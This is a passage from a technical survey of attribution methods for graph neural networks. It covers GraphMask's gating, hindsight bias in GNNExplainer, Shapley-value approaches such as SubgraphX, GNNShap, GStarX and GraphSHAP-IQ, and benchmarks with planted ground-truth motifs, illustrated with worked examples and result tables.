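With $l=-0.1$ and $r=1.1$, a value of $s=0.05$ becomes −0.04, which clipping turns into 0. The gate now has a positive probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and training can still use derivatives for the values in between. The score of an edge is the probability that its gate is not 0.

GraphMask minimises the number of open gates while keeping the output nearly unchanged:

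$$\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\pi,b}\;\sum_{G}\Big[\sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)}\mathbf 1\big[z_{uv}^{(k)}\neq0\big]+\lambda\big(D[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)]-\delta\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the parameters of the network that chooses the gates, $b$ for the replacement vectors, and $D$ for the difference between the outputs on the full graph and the masked graph $G_S$. Whenever $D$ exceeds the tolerance $\delta$, the multiplier $\lambda$ grows and increases the penalty for closing more gates. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use $\delta=0.03$. They start with all gates open and add gates one layer at a time from the top, which they found helpful in training.

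The explainer computes the gate for a message in layer $k$ from only the message and the vectors of its two nodes at that layer, without taking later layers or the final prediction as input. It applies the same fixed function everywhere, so similar vectors get similar gates. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) bounds how much GraphMask's scores can change after a small change to a node, in terms of how much the node vectors change.

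### Overfitting to a single example

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed the shared explainer to avoid what they call hindsight bias. A search that is given the network's prediction can find a tiny subgraph that reproduces it, even if the network used much more of the graph.

They demonstrated this in 2020 with star-shaped graphs. Each had a centre, 6 to 12 outer nodes and coloured edges, and a one-layer network had to decide whether one given colour was more common than another. The network answered every case correctly, so it must have counted all the edges of both colours, and those edges are therefore the correct explanation.

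| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest subgraph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained on a dataset | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Precision is the percentage of selected edges that belong to the explanation, recall is the percentage of the explanation's edges that a method selected, and F1 combines the two. The information bottleneck is a method from image analysis that replaces part of a signal with noise.

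Suppose a graph has three red edges and one blue edge, and the network has to predict whether red is more common. A single red edge gives the same answer, so GNNExplainer keeps one and drops the other three edges. If red isn't more common, an empty graph gives the right answer. GNNExplainer's result is nearly identical to that of the exhaustive search, which confirms that these are good solutions to its optimization problem, but they don't describe what the network counted.

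Integrated gradients found most of the correct edges but needed a cut-off to select them, and its scores varied so much with the number of edges that no single cut-off worked for every graph.

The test suits a shared explainer especially well. The explainer gets the same input for every red edge in a graph, so it must keep them all or drop them all. It would have trouble with a network that takes a maximum over each node's neighbours, because whether a message matters then depends on the other messages, which aren't part of the gate's input.

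### The question-answering test by layer

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to the three-layer question-answering network from the discussion of integrated gradients. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities in a set of documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. The methods disagreed about which layers matter:

| Layer | GNNExplainer | GraphMask, separate optimisation | GraphMask, trained on a dataset | Accuracy without the layer's edges |
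|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 4.3% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 11.9% | 8.6% | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| Top | 83.8% | 91.0% | 19.6% | 52.0% |

The GNNExplainer column gives each layer's share of the total score, and the GraphMask columns give each layer's share of the edges kept. Only the GraphMask explainer trained on a dataset ranks the layers in the same order as the drops in accuracy. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's masks by hand and found that a few top-layer edges into the predicted answer were usually enough to reproduce the prediction.

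The accuracy column is an imperfect reference. Removing every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, still left accuracy at 45.2%, compared with 33.1% after dropping the bottom layer alone. This is probably because GraphMask replaces the messages it removes with learned ones, while the layer test dropped the edges outright. Part of the fall to 33.1% may therefore come from the disruption caused by missing messages rather than from lost information.

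Because the gates are either open or closed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues could count the edges that remained. Most of the edges kept in the bottom layer joined mentions with no other relation, but GraphMask dropped all such edges in the upper two layers. The network seems to use them only in the bottom layer, to gather context. An earlier experiment had suggested that coreference edges, which link phrases such as a name and a later "she", add little. GraphMask still kept some of them, but only 2.3% of those kept joined mentions whose text also matched, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset.

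A second task, finding the arguments of a verb or noun in a sentence, tested whether a network's own gates can serve as explanations. The network already multiplied each message by a trained gate. Dropping the messages with unusually low gates removed 42% of the edges and lowered the F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages from the same network with a loss of less than 1%. The gates apparently adjust the scale of messages and don't indicate which ones the network needs.

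### Fractional gates leak information

A gate of 0.1 makes a message smaller but doesn't remove the information in it, and later parts of the network may scale the message up again. In the mean model with gates applied before averaging, suppose $v$'s self-loop also has a gate and all four gates are 0.01. The output is $(0.03+0.01-0.02)/0.04=0.5$, the same as on the full graph. The size penalty has fallen by 99%, although the network still uses every edge. Layer normalisation can have a similar effect.

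GNNExplainer's final cut-off can then remove something important. Suppose $v$ in the sum model had ten more neighbours with the feature 1, each with a gate of 0.3. Together they would add 3 to the output during the search, but a cut-off of 0.5 would delete them all.

The search for a mask also uses gradients from graphs with fractional edge weights, even when the network was trained only on unweighted graphs. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a GCN that recognises whether a random graph contains a house-shaped or a ring-shaped group of nodes. It was accurate only when all the edge weights were close to 1. In one example, it misclassified a graph when the edges of the decisive shape had a weight of 0.9 and the rest had 0.3, although a good soft mask would produce weights like these.

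Their solution, STORE, trains a substitute network on the original graphs and on copies in which likely explanation edges have high weights and other edges have low ones, then explains the substitute. They measured accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a correct edge gets a higher score than an incorrect one. On molecules that cause mutations, PGExplainer improved from 0.533, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, to 0.774. GNNExplainer rose only from 0.707 to 0.720, and it got slightly worse on benzene rings.

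The explanation now describes a different network from the original. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks have the same explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each graph has only one correct explanation. A user can't assume that either condition holds, especially when checking whether a network relies on the wrong features.

### Restarts that disagree

GNNExplainer starts from random gates, so two runs on the same prediction can return different masks. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compared ten-edge explanations across runs and found GNNExplainer the least stable of the methods tested. Two runs typically shared six or seven of the ten edges (a Jaccard similarity of around 0.5). Explanation quality was similar across runs, which suggests that many predictions have several masks that work about equally well.

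The sum model shows how this can happen. With $\alpha=0.03$ and $\beta=1$, keeping $a$ and $b$ gives a total loss of 0.0782, while keeping only $a$ gives 0.0786. If the other gates start at 0.5, the search ends with $b$ in the mask when $b$'s gate starts at 0.6, but without it when that gate starts at 0.2.

Running the search for longer may not help. Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarts often gave weakly correlated edge rankings, and in trial runs of up to 1,600 steps they did not establish a point at which the rankings settled.

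Shared explainers tend to be more consistent. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), the top six edges differed between runs by an average of 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer, on trees with attached grids. The paper adds a loss term that makes the network's hidden vectors on the masked graph resemble those on the full graph. This reduced the differences to 2.13 and 0.13, presumably because it rules out masks that produce the right answer in an unusual way. On molecules, the differences fell by a smaller proportion. GNNExplainer's average dropped from 4.78 edges to 3.85, and PGExplainer's dropped from 3.42 to 1.15.

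For GraphMask, Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement across five random seeds with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 on question answering and 0.74 to 0.79 on the sentence task.

A shared explainer's accuracy can still vary a lot when the GNN is retrained. Chen and colleagues retrained both the GNN and the explainer with ten seeds. On the graphs with houses and rings, PGExplainer's AUROC averaged 0.672 with a standard deviation of 0.326, so some runs were near perfect and others probably ranked the edges almost backwards. Their experiment doesn't separate the variation due to the GNN from that due to the explainer.

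Averaging the masks from several restarts gives a steadier ranking but hides why the masks differ. If either of two edges is enough for a prediction, each may appear in about half of the masks and average about 0.5. An edge that barely matters could have the same average if its gate stays near its random starting value. Looking at the individual masks can distinguish the two cases, because interchangeable edges rarely appear in the same mask.

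## How is credit shared when nodes or edges matter only together?

Edges that can replace one another cause problems for occlusion as well as for learned masks. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two edges is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, although the prediction depends on them. In the two-edge chain, where the output needs both edges, each edge gets full credit, so the scores add up to twice the output.

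Both errors arise because occlusion removes one edge at a time and leaves the rest of the graph in place. In *GStarX*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) make the same point about nodes, since the effect of two important nodes may appear only when both are missing. This could happen in a molecule with two nitro groups. If one group is enough for the label "mutagenic", removing either one alone barely changes the prediction.

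### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory that dates from 1953, divides a team's earnings among its members. In a GNN, the members, or players, can be nodes or edges. The earnings $F(S)$ are the output when only the players in the set $S$, a coalition, are present. To compute the score of player $i$, we add the players in a random order, record how much the output changes when $i$ joins, and average over all orders:

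$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$.

If either of two edges is enough, the first one added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each edge comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. If both are needed, only the second one added raises the output, and each again scores 1/2.

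The Shapley value is the only score with all four properties that Muschalik and colleagues list: the scores are complete, a player that never changes the output gets a score of 0, two players with identical effects get the same score, and a player's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model.

For the mean model under structural deletion, the three edges give eight coalitions:

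| Edges present | none | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a,b$ | $a,c$ | $b,c$ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.333 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.5 |

The edge from $a$ can join four of them:

| Edges already present | Share of orders | Change when $a$ joins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| $b$ | 1/6 | 0.833 |
| $c$ | 1/6 | 1.333 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1/3 | 0.833 |

The weighted average is 1.139. Occlusion uses only the last row. The same calculation for the other edges gives the last column below.

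| Edge | Structural deletion, one at a time | Integrated gradients, gate before averaging | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $v$ | 0.833 | 1.245 | 1.139 |
| $b$ to $v$ | 0.167 | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| $c$ to $v$ | −0.833 | −1.066 | −0.944 |
| Sum | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are close to the integrated gradients, and both sets add up to the output, but the Shapley values use only graphs in which each edge is either fully present or absent. They still depend on how an edge's absence is defined. Under message suppression, the mean model adds up its messages, so the Shapley values equal the occlusion scores of 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5.

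The main drawback is how quickly the number of network runs grows. Three edges require eight runs, but 30 require more than a billion. The methods below reduce this number by sampling coalitions, limiting the players or using the graph's structure.

### Groups as players in SubgraphX

SubgraphX (Yuan et al.) searches for a connected group of nodes with a high Shapley value, treating the whole group as one player and each surrounding node as another. This suits parts that matter only together, because a pair of interchangeable or jointly necessary parts gets the full score of 1 when treated as one player. A group's score generally differs from the sum of its members' scores. In the mean model under structural deletion, the edges from $a$ and $b$ score 1.417 as one player, while their separate scores add up to 1.444.

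Even a small molecule has too many connected groups to test them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the full graph, and each branch deletes one node. In each of 20 rounds, the search follows branches down to a subgraph small enough to serve as an explanation. At every step it takes the branch with the highest value of

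$$Q+\lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1+C}.$$

$Q$ is the average score of the small subgraphs that earlier rounds reached through this branch, and $R$ is the Shapley value of the subgraph directly below it. $C$ is the number of visits to the branch, and the sum is the total number of visits to all the branches at that point. The second term favours promising branches that the search has rarely tried, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

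SubgraphX estimates each Shapley value from 100 random coalitions. The other players are only the nodes within $L$ steps of the group, where $L$ is the number of layers. Yuan and colleagues measured the time and fidelity on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms:

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| Same search with players from the whole graph | 865.4 | 0.53 |
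| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

They credit their approximations with making the search 11 times faster. But the slower version sampled 1,000 coalitions per score instead of 100, which probably accounts for most of the difference. When the search used every coalition instead of a sample, it took more than ten hours.

The search also considers only 12 nodes for deletion at each step. When these were the nodes with the fewest edges, an explanation took 107 seconds and had a fidelity of 0.66. Choosing the nodes with the most edges cut the time to 22 seconds, because each deletion removes more of the graph, but fidelity fell to 0.61.

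### Fitting a linear model in GraphSVX and GNNShap

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Suppose a linear model predicts the output of a coalition by adding up one number $\phi_i$ for each player present, plus a constant $\phi_0$. The numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\pi_{|S|}\Big[F(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad \pi_s=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

are the Shapley values, provided that the model is exact for the empty and the full coalition. In the mean model, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again 1.139, 0.306 and −0.944. The advantage of regression is that it can also use a sample of coalitions, although the result is then only an estimate.

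GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, fits such a model to predict a node's label. Its players are the other nodes in the receptive field and the target node's own features. Nodes beyond the receptive field would score 0, so leaving them out involves no approximation. GraphSVX also drops features whose values are close to average, which could matter if an average value is informative.

With $D$ nodes and $B$ features, there are $2^{D+B}$ coalitions. GraphSVX reduces this number to $2^D+2^B$ by testing features with the target isolated, then testing nodes with all features present. It samples from these coalitions, starting with the very small and very large ones.

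Testing features and nodes separately can change how they share the credit. Suppose the output is the product of $v$'s feature and $a$'s feature, both equal to 1, and an absent feature or node contributes 0. The Shapley value gives $v$'s feature and node $a$ 1/2 each. GraphSVX gives $v$'s feature 0, because it tests that feature with $v$ isolated, when the output is always 0, and it gives node $a$ the full 1. Duval and Malliaros report that separate sampling gave identical explanations in their tests, but this example shows that it won't for every network.

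*GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) treats edges as players and samples coalitions of every size. A target node in Cora has 159 relevant edges on average, which gives about $7\times10^{47}$ coalitions, and GNNShap samples 10,000 to 50,000 of them. It first removes edges whose messages can't reach the target, an average of 78 per node on Cora. It also skips about 20% of the network runs because those coalitions leave the target without incoming edges, so the output is already known. A GPU evaluates the rest in large batches.

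The table shows results for a two-layer GCN on Cora. The first results column gives the change in predicted probability after removing the ten highest-scoring edges, which should be large. The second gives the change after removing the lowest-scoring 30% of edges, which should be small.

| Method | Top ten removed | Lowest 30% removed | Seconds for 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 0.206 | 0.009 | 6.7 |
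| GNNShap with GraphSVX's sampling | 0.200 | 0.062 | 24.1 |
| GraphSVX | 0.178 | 0.074 | 908 |
| Saliency | 0.108 | 0.021 | 0.35 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.032 | 0.030 | 96 |

The second row separates the effect of sampling from that of the other changes. Medium-sized coalitions hardly help to find the most important edges, but they help a great deal in recognising unimportant ones. The comparison with GraphSVX is less even because GraphSVX had only 1,000 samples and Akkas converted its node scores to edge scores by averaging the scores of each edge's two endpoints. Akkas left out SubgraphX because it took more than 6,000 seconds for 15 small neighbourhoods in Cora.

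Raising the number of samples from 10,000 to 50,000 barely changed GNNShap's fidelity. This suggests that the rankings are stable, but it doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate, and Akkas acknowledges that the sampling has no guarantee. In a network of physics co-authors, one target node has 10,530 relevant edges. With 10,000 samples, its regression has fewer observations than unknowns, so the data don't determine a unique set of scores.

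### Connected coalitions in GStarX

The Shapley value takes no account of which players are connected, and Zhang and colleagues think this makes it a poor fit for graphs. Their example is a positive sentence containing the phrases "quite good-natured" and "not a bad way", represented as a graph of words with grammatical links as edges. The coalition of "not" and "good" lowers the score of "good", although "not" belongs with "bad" and has no direct link to "good".

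GStarX therefore uses the Hamiache-Navarro value, which lets only connected nodes cooperate. It starts with the surplus from adding a neighbouring node $j$ to a connected coalition $S$:

$$p(j,S)=F(S\cup\{j\})-F(S)-F(\{j\}).$$

Each connected coalition then receives a fraction $\tau$ of its surpluses with all neighbouring nodes:

$$F^*(S)=F(S)+\tau\sum_{j\text{ next to }S}p(j,S).$$

A disconnected coalition gets the sum of the values of its connected pieces. Repeating the step with $F^*$ in place of $F$ makes the values converge, and the final value of a single node is its score. Under mild conditions, the result doesn't depend on $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues compare the procedure to message passing, because nearby nodes exchange credit in more rounds than distant ones.

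Suppose a graph is a chain of three nodes, and the output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each node 1/3. The Hamiache-Navarro value gives the middle node 1/2 and each end node 1/4, because the end nodes are connected only through the middle one.

The extra credit is misleading if the network's output doesn't depend on the connection. Suppose a readout multiplies the values of the two end nodes and ignores the middle one. The Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The Hamiache-Navarro value never uses the output for the two end nodes alone, because they aren't connected, so it again returns 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, giving the irrelevant node the highest score.

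GStarX's exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of nodes, so it takes as much computation as exact Shapley values. For graphs above a chosen size, GStarX uses random sampling instead.

### Exact interactions in GraphSHAP-IQ

Shapley values can't distinguish interchangeable edges from jointly necessary ones, since both cases give 1/2 and 1/2. Telling them apart requires a separate score for the pair. The Möbius interaction of a set $S$ is the part of the output that appears only when all its members are present:

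$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(T).$$

The interaction between two edges is $F(\text{both})-F(\text{first})-F(\text{second})+F(\text{none})$. It equals $1-1-1+0=-1$ when either edge is enough and $1-0-0+0=1$ when both are needed. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the parts work together.

The interactions of all the sets add up to the output, but there are as many of them as there are coalitions. Muschalik and colleagues therefore also compute Shapley interactions, which summarise them in sets up to a chosen size. For the mean model under structural deletion, one common version gives the middle column below:

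| Edges | Möbius interactions | Shapley interactions up to pairs | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.5 | 1.472 | 1.139 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.306 |
| $c$ | −1 | −1.028 | −0.944 |
| $a,b$ | −0.667 | −0.583 | – |
| $a,c$ | −0.167 | −0.083 | – |
| $b,c$ | 0.167 | 0.25 | – |
| $a,b,c$ | 0.167 | – | – |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interaction between $a$ and $b$ is negative because each reduces the other's weight in the average. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members, so $a$ gets $1.5-0.667/2-0.167/2+0.167/3=1.139$.

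GraphSHAP-IQ (Muschalik et al.) computes these scores exactly for nodes by using each node's limited receptive field. If a set $S$ contains a node $k$ outside the receptive field of node $i$, the subsets of $S$ form pairs that differ only in whether they include $k$. Both subsets in a pair give the same final vector at $i$ but have opposite signs in the formula, so they cancel and the interaction of $S$ at $i$ is 0.

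A sum or mean readout followed by a linear output layer only adds up the contributions of the final vectors, so it can't create new interactions. An interaction in the whole network can therefore be non-zero only if all its nodes lie within $L$ steps of some common node. The number of network runs needed is the number of such sets, which is at most

$$\sum_{i}2^{|N_i^{(L)}|},$$

where $N_i^{(L)}$ is the set of nodes within $L$ steps of node $i$, including $i$ itself. For a chain of 20 nodes and one layer, 76 runs replace about a million. For one molecule of 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs instead of more than a billion.

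In an $L$-layer network, two nodes can interact even if they are $2L$ steps apart, because both may be within $L$ steps of a node halfway between them. In a one-layer network, for example, $a$ and $c$ can interact at a shared neighbour $v$ if $v$ applies a ReLU to their sum. SubgraphX would miss this interaction when scoring $a$, because it would leave out nodes more than one step from $a$, including $c$. Muschalik and colleagues make a similar objection to another Shapley method that uses only each node's own neighbourhood.

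The exact result has several conditions:

- The readout and the output layer must be linear, which excludes a max readout.
- The score must explain the raw class output, not the probability after the softmax.
- Masking a node must not affect vectors outside its range. GraphSHAP-IQ meets this condition by replacing features with a fixed baseline and leaving the edges in place.

The number of model runs still grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. A node with 40 neighbours would require more than two trillion runs, and extra layers enlarge every neighbourhood. On Mutagenicity, the reduction in runs fell from a factor of about 100,000 with one layer to about 100 with three. When exact computation would take too many runs, an approximate version computes only interactions up to a chosen size and assigns the remaining difference in output to whole neighbourhoods.

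To test the first condition, Muschalik and colleagues trained a pair of two-layer GCNs on Mutagenicity, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network as the readout. The two performed about equally well, but the one with the neural network readout had interactions between nodes that share no receptive field. Scores for single nodes and pairs were similar in both GCNs and highlighted the nitro group. A user who needs only these scores may therefore lose little by assuming a linear readout, although the evidence comes from a single dataset.

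The interactions can also show patterns that single-node scores do not show. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction involved exactly the ring's six carbon atoms. In a mutagenic molecule, the interactions along the bonds of the nitro groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms alone.

### Groups chosen before scoring

A cheaper way to capture joint effects is to divide the graph into groups first and then remove each group as a whole. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, do this with a method called SeeExplainer. A granular ball is a group of nearby nodes together with the edges between them. The method has four steps:

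1. For a graph of $n$ nodes, choose the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most edges as centres and assign every other node to one of them by a breadth-first search.
2. Try to split each ball around its two best-connected nodes. Keep the split if the ratio of edges to nodes, added over the two halves, is higher than the ratio in the original ball. Repeat until no ball splits.
3. Remove each ball, and each edge between balls, one at a time and record the change in output.
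4. Keep every ball or edge whose score is higher than the average score for removing a single edge of the original graph.

SeeExplainer runs the network roughly once for each edge, ball and connection between balls, so it needs little more compute than occlusion. But its first two steps use only the graph, not the network, so it assumes which edges work together instead of measuring this as Shapley interactions do.

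The splitting rule is also biased towards small balls, because it adds the two ratios instead of averaging them. A nitro group has three atoms and two bonds, a ratio of 2/3. Splitting off one oxygen gives $1/2+0$, so the group stays together. A benzene ring has six atoms and six bonds, a ratio of 1. Cutting it into two chains of three atoms gives $2/3+2/3$, so the ring splits, even though Muschalik and colleagues found that its six atoms act jointly. The method also can't handle redundancy between balls. If a molecule has two nitro groups in separate balls and either is enough for the prediction, each ball scores 0.

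Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten datasets with a GIN and a GCN. Their fidelity score is how much the output falls when the explanation is removed minus how much it falls when only the explanation is kept, so higher is better. SeeExplainer had the highest score in all 20 comparisons. The table compares it with EiG-Search, which ranks edges by removing them one at a time.

| Dataset and network | SeeExplainer | EiG-Search |
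|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 78.6 | 55.6 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 87.7 | 57.7 |
| ENZYMES, GIN | 69.2 | 26.6 |
| DHFR, GCN | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| DD, GCN | 96.1 | 88.5 |

These numbers are hard to interpret because the explanations may differ in size. The scores are averages over five settings that leave out 50% to 90% of the graph, but SeeExplainer determines the size of its explanation itself and returns the same subgraph in every setting. Chen and colleagues don't report how large these subgraphs are, so some of the advantage could come from larger explanations. They present SeeExplainer's nearly constant fidelity across the settings as evidence of stability, but it is nearly constant because the subgraph doesn't change.

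An ablation test gives more direct evidence of joint effects. On MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules, the full explanation of the GIN scored 64.2, much more than the balls alone (16.1) and the connecting edges alone (11.5) added together. The full explanation scored higher than the sum of the separate scores in 11 of the 20 comparisons and lower in the other nine.

This suggests that the balls and the connecting edges often work together, but not that the balls are the right groups. Starting with two balls instead of $\sqrt n$ changed the GIN's score on MUTAG only from 64.2 to 62.3 and slightly improved its score on Mutagenicity. Random connected groups of the same sizes would be a useful control. The tests also include no Shapley-based method, so they don't show how much accuracy a user loses by choosing the groups in advance.

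## Do the methods find the right parts when the answer is known?

Researchers can test an attribution method directly if they know which parts of a graph determine its label. Ying and colleagues built such a test by attaching small house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph. A good explanation for a node in a house should highlight that house. In chemistry, if a molecule's label depends on whether it contains a benzene ring, software can find the ring and mark its atoms as the correct answer.

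### Scoring an attribution against the answer

Most of these tests report AUROC, the probability that a random correct node scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the answer key for the sum model lists $a$ and $c$, the two neighbours that change the output most. AUROC then compares four pairs: $a$ with $v$, $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $v$, and $c$ with $b$.

| Score | $v$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | AUROC |
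|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input, absolute value | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Saliency gets 0.5 because the scores in every pair are tied. Gradient times input also gets 0.5, because it ranks $a$ first and $c$ last. Taking the absolute values of the gradient times input scores raises its result to 1, so a test's result can depend on how it treats negative scores.

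AUROC can also be high when the top of the ranking is wrong. In a graph with 5 correct nodes and 100 incorrect ones, suppose the five highest scores all go to incorrect nodes and the correct nodes come next. Each correct node still scores higher than 95 of the 100 incorrect nodes, so the AUROC is 0.95. Even an AUROC of 1 guarantees only that some cut-off separates the correct nodes from the rest, and a user who doesn't already know which nodes are correct doesn't know where that cut-off is.

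In an early comparison in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021), GNNExplainer scored higher than saliency on all three types of graph: 0.925 versus 0.882 on graphs with planted houses, 0.948 versus 0.905 on trees with planted cycles, and 0.875 versus 0.667 on trees with planted grids.

### The lead of CAM and integrated gradients in 2020

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2020, mostly on molecules. Four of their tasks ask whether a molecule contains certain groups of atoms:

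- a benzene ring
- a fluoride and a carbonyl group
- an unbranched alkane chain and a carbonyl group
- an amine group, an ether group and a benzene ring

The datasets contain equal numbers of molecules for each combination of groups present and absent. In the second task, a network that detected only fluoride would therefore misclassify the quarter of molecules that have fluoride but no carbonyl.

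A fifth task is to predict a measure of solubility that a standard chemical model computes from a fixed weight for each type of atom. Those weights are the correct attribution, and the test uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare their ranking of the atoms with the attribution method's ranking. Three further tasks use synthetic graphs from Ying and colleagues.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 model configurations for each combination of task, architecture and attribution method. They averaged the attribution results over the most accurate 10% of the models, all of which had predictive performance above 95%. CAM and integrated gradients performed best across tasks and architectures, and 90% of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. The results of these two methods also varied least between configurations, although only 37.5% of those comparisons were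 significant. Attention weights performed poorly, and most methods did worse on graph attention networks than on other architectures.

They also made small changes to molecules without changing the correct answer or the predicted label. No method got better or worse on average, but CAM's results varied least. They recommend CAM with a GCN, and integrated gradients where the architecture doesn't support CAM.

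These results cover only some of the methods in use today. The comparison included gradient times input, SmoothGrad, two versions of Grad-CAM and attention weights, but not occlusion, learned masks or Shapley values. The training data also helped integrated gradients somewhat, because it included neutral graphs that the method could use as baselines.

### Other tasks favour other methods

Longa and colleagues compared twelve methods on eight architectures and six datasets, four for graph classification and two for node classification. The planted parts include grids, houses and stars. The researchers converted edge scores to node scores by averaging over the edges at each node, then computed the AUROC against the planted answer. They call this AUROC plausibility.

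| Best plausibility | Graph classification | Node classification |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairing | Saliency on edges, with GraphConv | Grad-CAM, with GraphSAGE |
| Average over architectures | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer |
| Type of method | Perturbation | Gradient |
| Edge or node scores | Edge | Node |

GraphConv is a layer that sums the neighbours' vectors, each multiplied by the weight of its edge.

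Neither CAM nor integrated gradients performs best in this table. The data probably explain much of the difference from the 2020 results. A molecule's nodes carry atom types, but only one of the four graph classification datasets here, the one with coloured nodes, has informative node features. On the other three, methods that score node features have little information to use. Guided backpropagation, which scores nodes, gave the best single result on the coloured dataset.

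The rankings also somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because Longa and colleagues kept only the class with the best result for each combination of method and architecture. A method that explains one class well and another badly can still rank high.

In graph classification, GCNs were on average the easiest architecture to explain and GINs the hardest, even though each GIN layer contained only a single-layer network. Longa and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because most methods were developed and tested on GCNs.

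Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk returned to real molecules in 2025 with a benchmark called B-XAIC. Matuszek and colleagues describe it as 50,000 molecules and seven tasks with known answers. It also tests explanations of molecules that lack the motif, where no atom should stand out. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the atom scores, an explanation passes when every score lies between

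$$Q_1-1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\quad\text{and}\quad Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

A method that gives every atom a score of 0 always passes this test, so the test is useful only alongside one on molecules that contain the motif.

### The network may not use the planted part

All of these benchmarks use trained networks. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that if an attribution misses the planted motif, the method may have failed, or the network may have learned to use something else. In the second case, the benchmark gives a low score to a method that describes the network correctly and a high score to one that highlights the motif anyway.

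Half of the graphs in Longa and colleagues' grid dataset contain a grid of nine nodes, and the random part of each graph contains no squares, so a network can identify the class from a single square of four nodes. An attribution that gave those four nodes a score of 1 and all other nodes 0 would describe such a network perfectly, but its AUROC against the whole grid would be only 0.72.

A network can be highly accurate without having learned the intended rule. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which generates typical graphs for each class, tested a network with an accuracy of 0.9964 on planted motifs. Graphs in one class contained four nodes that were all connected to each other. The network also predicted that class for six of seven other motifs, so it had learned a looser rule.

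A network may also learn only one of two classes and treat the other as the default. Longa and colleagues call such networks "lazy". In one dataset, the positive graphs contain both a grid and a house, and the negative graphs contain only one of them. Explanations of the positive class could match both the planted answer and the network's behaviour. For the negative class, explanations that matched the planted answer tended to reflect the network's behaviour poorly. This would be expected if the network predicts "negative" because a motif is missing, since highlighting nodes in the graph can't show what is absent.

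Longa and colleagues trained networks to classify graphs by their number of star-shaped parts, then gave them one, two, three or four stars without the rest of the graph. Whatever the number, every network predicted the class for three or four stars, so the stars alone aren't enough to reproduce the predictions on the full graphs. But a graph of only stars is unlike the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the networks normally use the other nodes.

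Faber and colleagues' published code has three test sets, called infection, community and saturation. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), the group used these sets to test saliency, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the effects of random changes.

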